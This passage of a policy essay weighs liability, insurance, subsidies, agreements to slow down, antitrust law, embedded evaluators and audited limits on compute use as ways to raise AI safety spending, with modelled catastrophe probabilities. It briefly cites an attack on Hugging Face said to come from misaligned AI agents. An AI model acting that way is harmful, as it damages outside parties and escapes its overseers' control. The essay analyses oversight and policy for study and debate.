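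Insurers have little data on AI disasters, so their prices would partly be guesses. They could still refuse to cover a developer that failed an inspection. Buyers would benefit too, because an insurer that stands to lose billions has more reason than a customer to check whether a safeguard works.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed in 2024 that courts use smaller accidents to charge for the risk of larger ones. Suppose an accident causes $20 million of damage, but the evidence shows that the developer had run a 0.1% risk of a $1 trillion disaster. If the disaster had happened, the victims could have collected only $100 billion. A court could therefore add the expected harm that it would have been unable to collect:

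0.1% × ($1 trillion − $100 billion) = $900 million

The developer can pay that sum, and the prospect of paying it gives all developers a reason to prevent near misses. Weil's proposal might cover cases like OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the attack caused minimal economic damage, but that a similarly misaligned group of more capable AI agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within 6–12 months.

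The proposal depends on courts estimating a risk on which experts disagree by factors of hundreds. If a court estimated the risk at 0.001% instead of 0.1%, the extra charge would fall from $900 million to $9 million. No court can collect anything after an extinction, so addressing that risk would depend entirely on charges or rules imposed beforehand.

### Subsidies

A subsidy can make up the difference between what a safeguard is worth to society and what it is worth to the developer. In the same example, a grant of slightly more than $200 million would lead the company to adopt the $300 million safeguard, and society would gain $1 billion. Subsidies suit safety research particularly well because rivals can use the results without paying for them. A government can make publication a condition of the grant.

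Subsidies can also pay for work that would have happened anyway. Suppose a developer spends $2.4 billion a year on safety research, and a government offers to pay half of all such spending. If the developer raises its spending to $3 billion, taxpayers pay $1.5 billion for only $600 million of extra research. If the developer responded in the same way to a subsidy for half of the increase alone, taxpayers would pay $300 million. But that would reward companies that had previously spent little, and encourage them to relabel other research as safety.

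A grant can also change the outcome of a race. In the two-developer game, paying each careful developer more than 20 would make care the better choice, just as a penalty of 20 for haste would. But grants are an expensive way to stop a race. They would cost taxpayers more than 40 in a contest for a prize of 100, while a penalty that worked would cost them only its enforcement.

According to Gan, Jones ends his paper by raising the possibility of taxing chips and spending the revenue on safety. A 1% tax on Anthropic's compute spending of nearly $10 billion in a quarter would raise about $100 million. The tax would also make compute more expensive, and *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* found that neither higher compute prices nor subsidies for the most careful developer always improve safety.

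Gan also cites Guerreiro and colleagues (2023), who showed that taxes are not enough when developers disagree about the risk. A tax high enough to restrain a worried developer may hardly affect an optimistic one, and the optimist may be more dangerous.

Even a well-targeted subsidy can lose part of its effect if developers respond by developing AI faster. Governments can reduce this problem by funding things that save careful developers time, such as faster tests, shared testing facilities or secure buildings that any laboratory can rent.

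### Agreements to slow down

In September 2026 Amodei argued for slowing the growth of AI capabilities because of the attack on Hugging Face and because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build more capable AI. He thought recursive self-improvement had sped up progress drastically since the summer. In 2023 he had seen little use for a pause, because models could not yet deceive or act for themselves to any significant degree. By 2026 he believed that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger, because models had become advanced enough for researchers to learn from their failures.

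His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. They check whether the company follows its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government support where the law would otherwise prevent it.
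3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, including China, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and has since begun working with such evaluators. The evaluators matter for any later agreement because they could discover a secret race early, and early discovery can be essential in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

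In November Amodei proposed that legislation include at least five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He wants a federal law to set a minimum and let states go further in most areas. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of the speed limit internally. Two weeks is short compared with the year or two Amodei hopes to gain. He still opposes a complete halt, which he considers infeasible and likely to let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

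### Is it legal to slow down together?

US antitrust law makes agreements among developers risky. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, without asking whether they did any good. They judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits for competition against their harm. An agreement to delay new models resembles a limit on output, and it could leave customers paying the same price for older products.

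Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust action may deter even clearly beneficial cooperation, such as joint testing and information sharing. According to a Lawfare article, a leading AI company expects it would slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. Legal uncertainty could therefore block an agreement that at least one large developer says it wants.

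Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. OpenAI's Sam Altman said safety work does not need to wait for one. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support for slowing down by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Public statements supporting a policy are much weaker evidence of an agreement than a signed plan to delay products, but the case shows that companies can be sued before they have agreed on any such plan.

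As an intermediate solution, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could issue guidance stating that they will judge honest safety research under the rule of reason, as Lawfare suggests. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most antitrust experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance.

Antitrust guidance would probably be enough for joint testing, but not for a joint pause. Customers could still sue, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that engineers could not ban competitive bidding on the grounds that low prices would endanger the public. Under the rule of reason, competitors cannot argue that competition itself is harmful. A law that sets the pace for every company avoids much of this difficulty, because companies can obey it without making agreements with each other.

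### Who should set the pace?

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry set its own pace. He believes Amodei is sincere, but points out that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone Anthropic's stock market listing. He thinks the proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them when they become inconvenient.

Karpf is particularly sceptical of the embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them with the supervisors who work inside banks, but governments require those supervisors and can impose heavy fines. Karpf notes that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators who earn a fifth of that may soon apply for a job at the company they inspect, and matching that salary would probably require money from people invested in the company's success. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting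 firm that failed to expose fraud at its client Enron.

Amodei's November proposal would partly address this by legally requiring evaluators. Their independence would still depend on who hires and pays them. A regulator could charge every frontier developer a fee and employ the evaluators itself, much as fees from national banks fund one of their US regulators. A hundred evaluators at $400,000 each would cost $40 million a year, a small sum for companies with billions in revenue. That cost doesn't justify letting companies choose their own evaluators, though public agencies may find it politically difficult to pay such salaries.

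Even perfectly honest inspectors can only check whether developers follow an agreement's terms. Developers negotiating among themselves would choose the pace best for them, and they bear only part of the harm from a disaster. Their agreement could end the race and still leave AI development faster than the public would want.

### Limits on how developers use compute

Larsen and Dean published a plan in November 2026 that would let outsiders check how quickly a developer is trying to improve its models. The developer first logs all its computing work. For each research job, the log lists who started it, the type of chip, the hours used, and the code and data. For work that runs a finished model, it lists the model and the number of tokens, plus the text itself unless the customer has a no-storage agreement.

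AI and human reviewers then sort the jobs. Anything that improves capability counts as capability research, even if it also improves safety. The developer publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an error estimate and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it did not count as capability research. An outside auditor checks the results. Larsen and Dean suggest that companies first include the disclosures in their SB 53 frameworks and later move them to financial reports, where false statements carry heavier penalties.

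They admit that a determined company could cheat this basic version by renting chips elsewhere or disguising its capability research. They think a 6% error is achievable, but only with additional measures.

Whether a 6% error is small enough depends on how far the limit reduces research. In their example, a developer cuts capability research from 66% of its compute to 20%. If the error is 6% of all compute, the true share might be 26%, which is still a large reduction. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, a cut to 20% would leave research at 55% of its former speed, and a cut to 26% at 63%.

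A limit on capability research also costs a developer less than switching off its chips would. In the example, the share of chips serving customers rises from 19% to 51%, which brings in revenue. But the gain may be modest. Gan cites estimates that demand for tokens grows only slightly faster than prices fall, so a developer that sold 10% more might have to cut its price by nearly 10%. The extra sales would bring in more revenue while customers still wanted more than the developer could supply.

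The limit alone does not increase safety research, because a developer can use all the freed compute to serve customers. The AI Futures Project has therefore proposed minimum shares of compute for both serving customers and transparent safety research.

### Should customers or capability research give up the compute?

If a regulator requires more safety research, the developer has to find the compute for it. Gan compares taking it from customers with taking it from capability research. Customers lose in both cases, because they either get less service now or wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research would free up when it finishes.

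In the baseline described earlier, customers start with 45% of the compute and give up 11.5% of the value of their service over 18 months, or about two months of service.

| Source and timing of extra safety compute | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| Customers; safety gets a constant 14.8% | 58% |
| Customers; safety gets 25.8% at first, then 5% | 52% |
| Customers; safety's share changes in up to twelve stages | 51% |
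| Either source, up to twelve stages | 50–51% |

Early safety work protects everything the developer builds later. It also takes less away from customers, because the developer has fewer chips and weaker models to serve them with at the start.

These figures depend on several assumptions:

- The starting probability of 75% is an assumption. If it is 25% instead, the twelve-stage plan lowers it to 14%.
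- A 12-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing, would lower the 75% to 40%, or the 25% to 10%. Gan uses this judgement to set how productive safety research is.
- Extra safety compute has diminishing returns, as before.
- Total compute doubles every six months.
- The danger ends once AI outperforms the best human experts.
- Safety research doesn't improve capability, and the regulator can see and enforce how the developer uses its compute.

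Each percentage point of compute taken from capability research delays the end of the period by 0.11 months, or about three days, which gives safety researchers more time. At the constant 14.8% share, taking another point from capability research therefore removes 25% more danger than taking it from customers. But the delay also makes customers wait longer for everything the finished AI would provide.

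The better source of chips for safety depends on how many chips customers could use once capability research ends. If they could immediately use all the freed chips, giving them 95% of the total, any delay would be a large loss, and the chips for safety should come only from current customers. If they could use no more than their original 45%, delay would lose little, and some of the chips should come from capability research too. The answer changes when customers could use 63.5% of the total.

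The answer also changes if capability research starts with more than 64% of compute, in which case it should give up some. Anthropic may be above that threshold. According to its accounts for the first half of 2026, at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. That figure includes free users and internal work, however, so the share for research could be below 64%. Larsen and Dean's example, with about two-thirds of compute in capability research, is close to the threshold.

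The case for slowing capability research is stronger for more ambitious safety targets, because taking more compute from customers does a lot of damage when they have little left. If customers give up 69% of the period's value instead of 11.5%, taking compute only from them lowers the probability of catastrophe to 30%. Also cutting capability research lowers it to 21%, even if customers could use all the freed chips later.

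The assumption that safety research leaves capability unchanged also matters. A regulator that sets a fixed rule without knowing whether this is true could leave the probability of catastrophe 5.9 percentage points higher than necessary in the baseline. Not knowing the other properties of safety research that Gan tested adds at most 0.15 points. This supports Larsen and Dean's decision to count mixed projects as capability research and to spend much of the auditing effort on how companies label their work.

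The five approaches address different causes of underspending, and each leaves at least one cause in place:

| Approach | Cause it addresses | Cause it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Binding rules | Pressure from rivals under the same law | Pressure from rivals abroad |
| Liability and insurance | Harm to outsiders, up to the amount a company or insurer can pay | The advantage of arriving first, and harm too large to compensate |
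| Subsidies | Safety research that benefits everyone but earns its developer little | The advantage of arriving first |
| Agreements among developers | Pressure from rivals that join | Harm to outsiders, which the companies can ignore when they set the pace |
| Limits on compute use | The race to improve capability, and outsiders' inability to check how developers use their chips | Weak incentives to fund safety research, unless the rule sets a minimum share |
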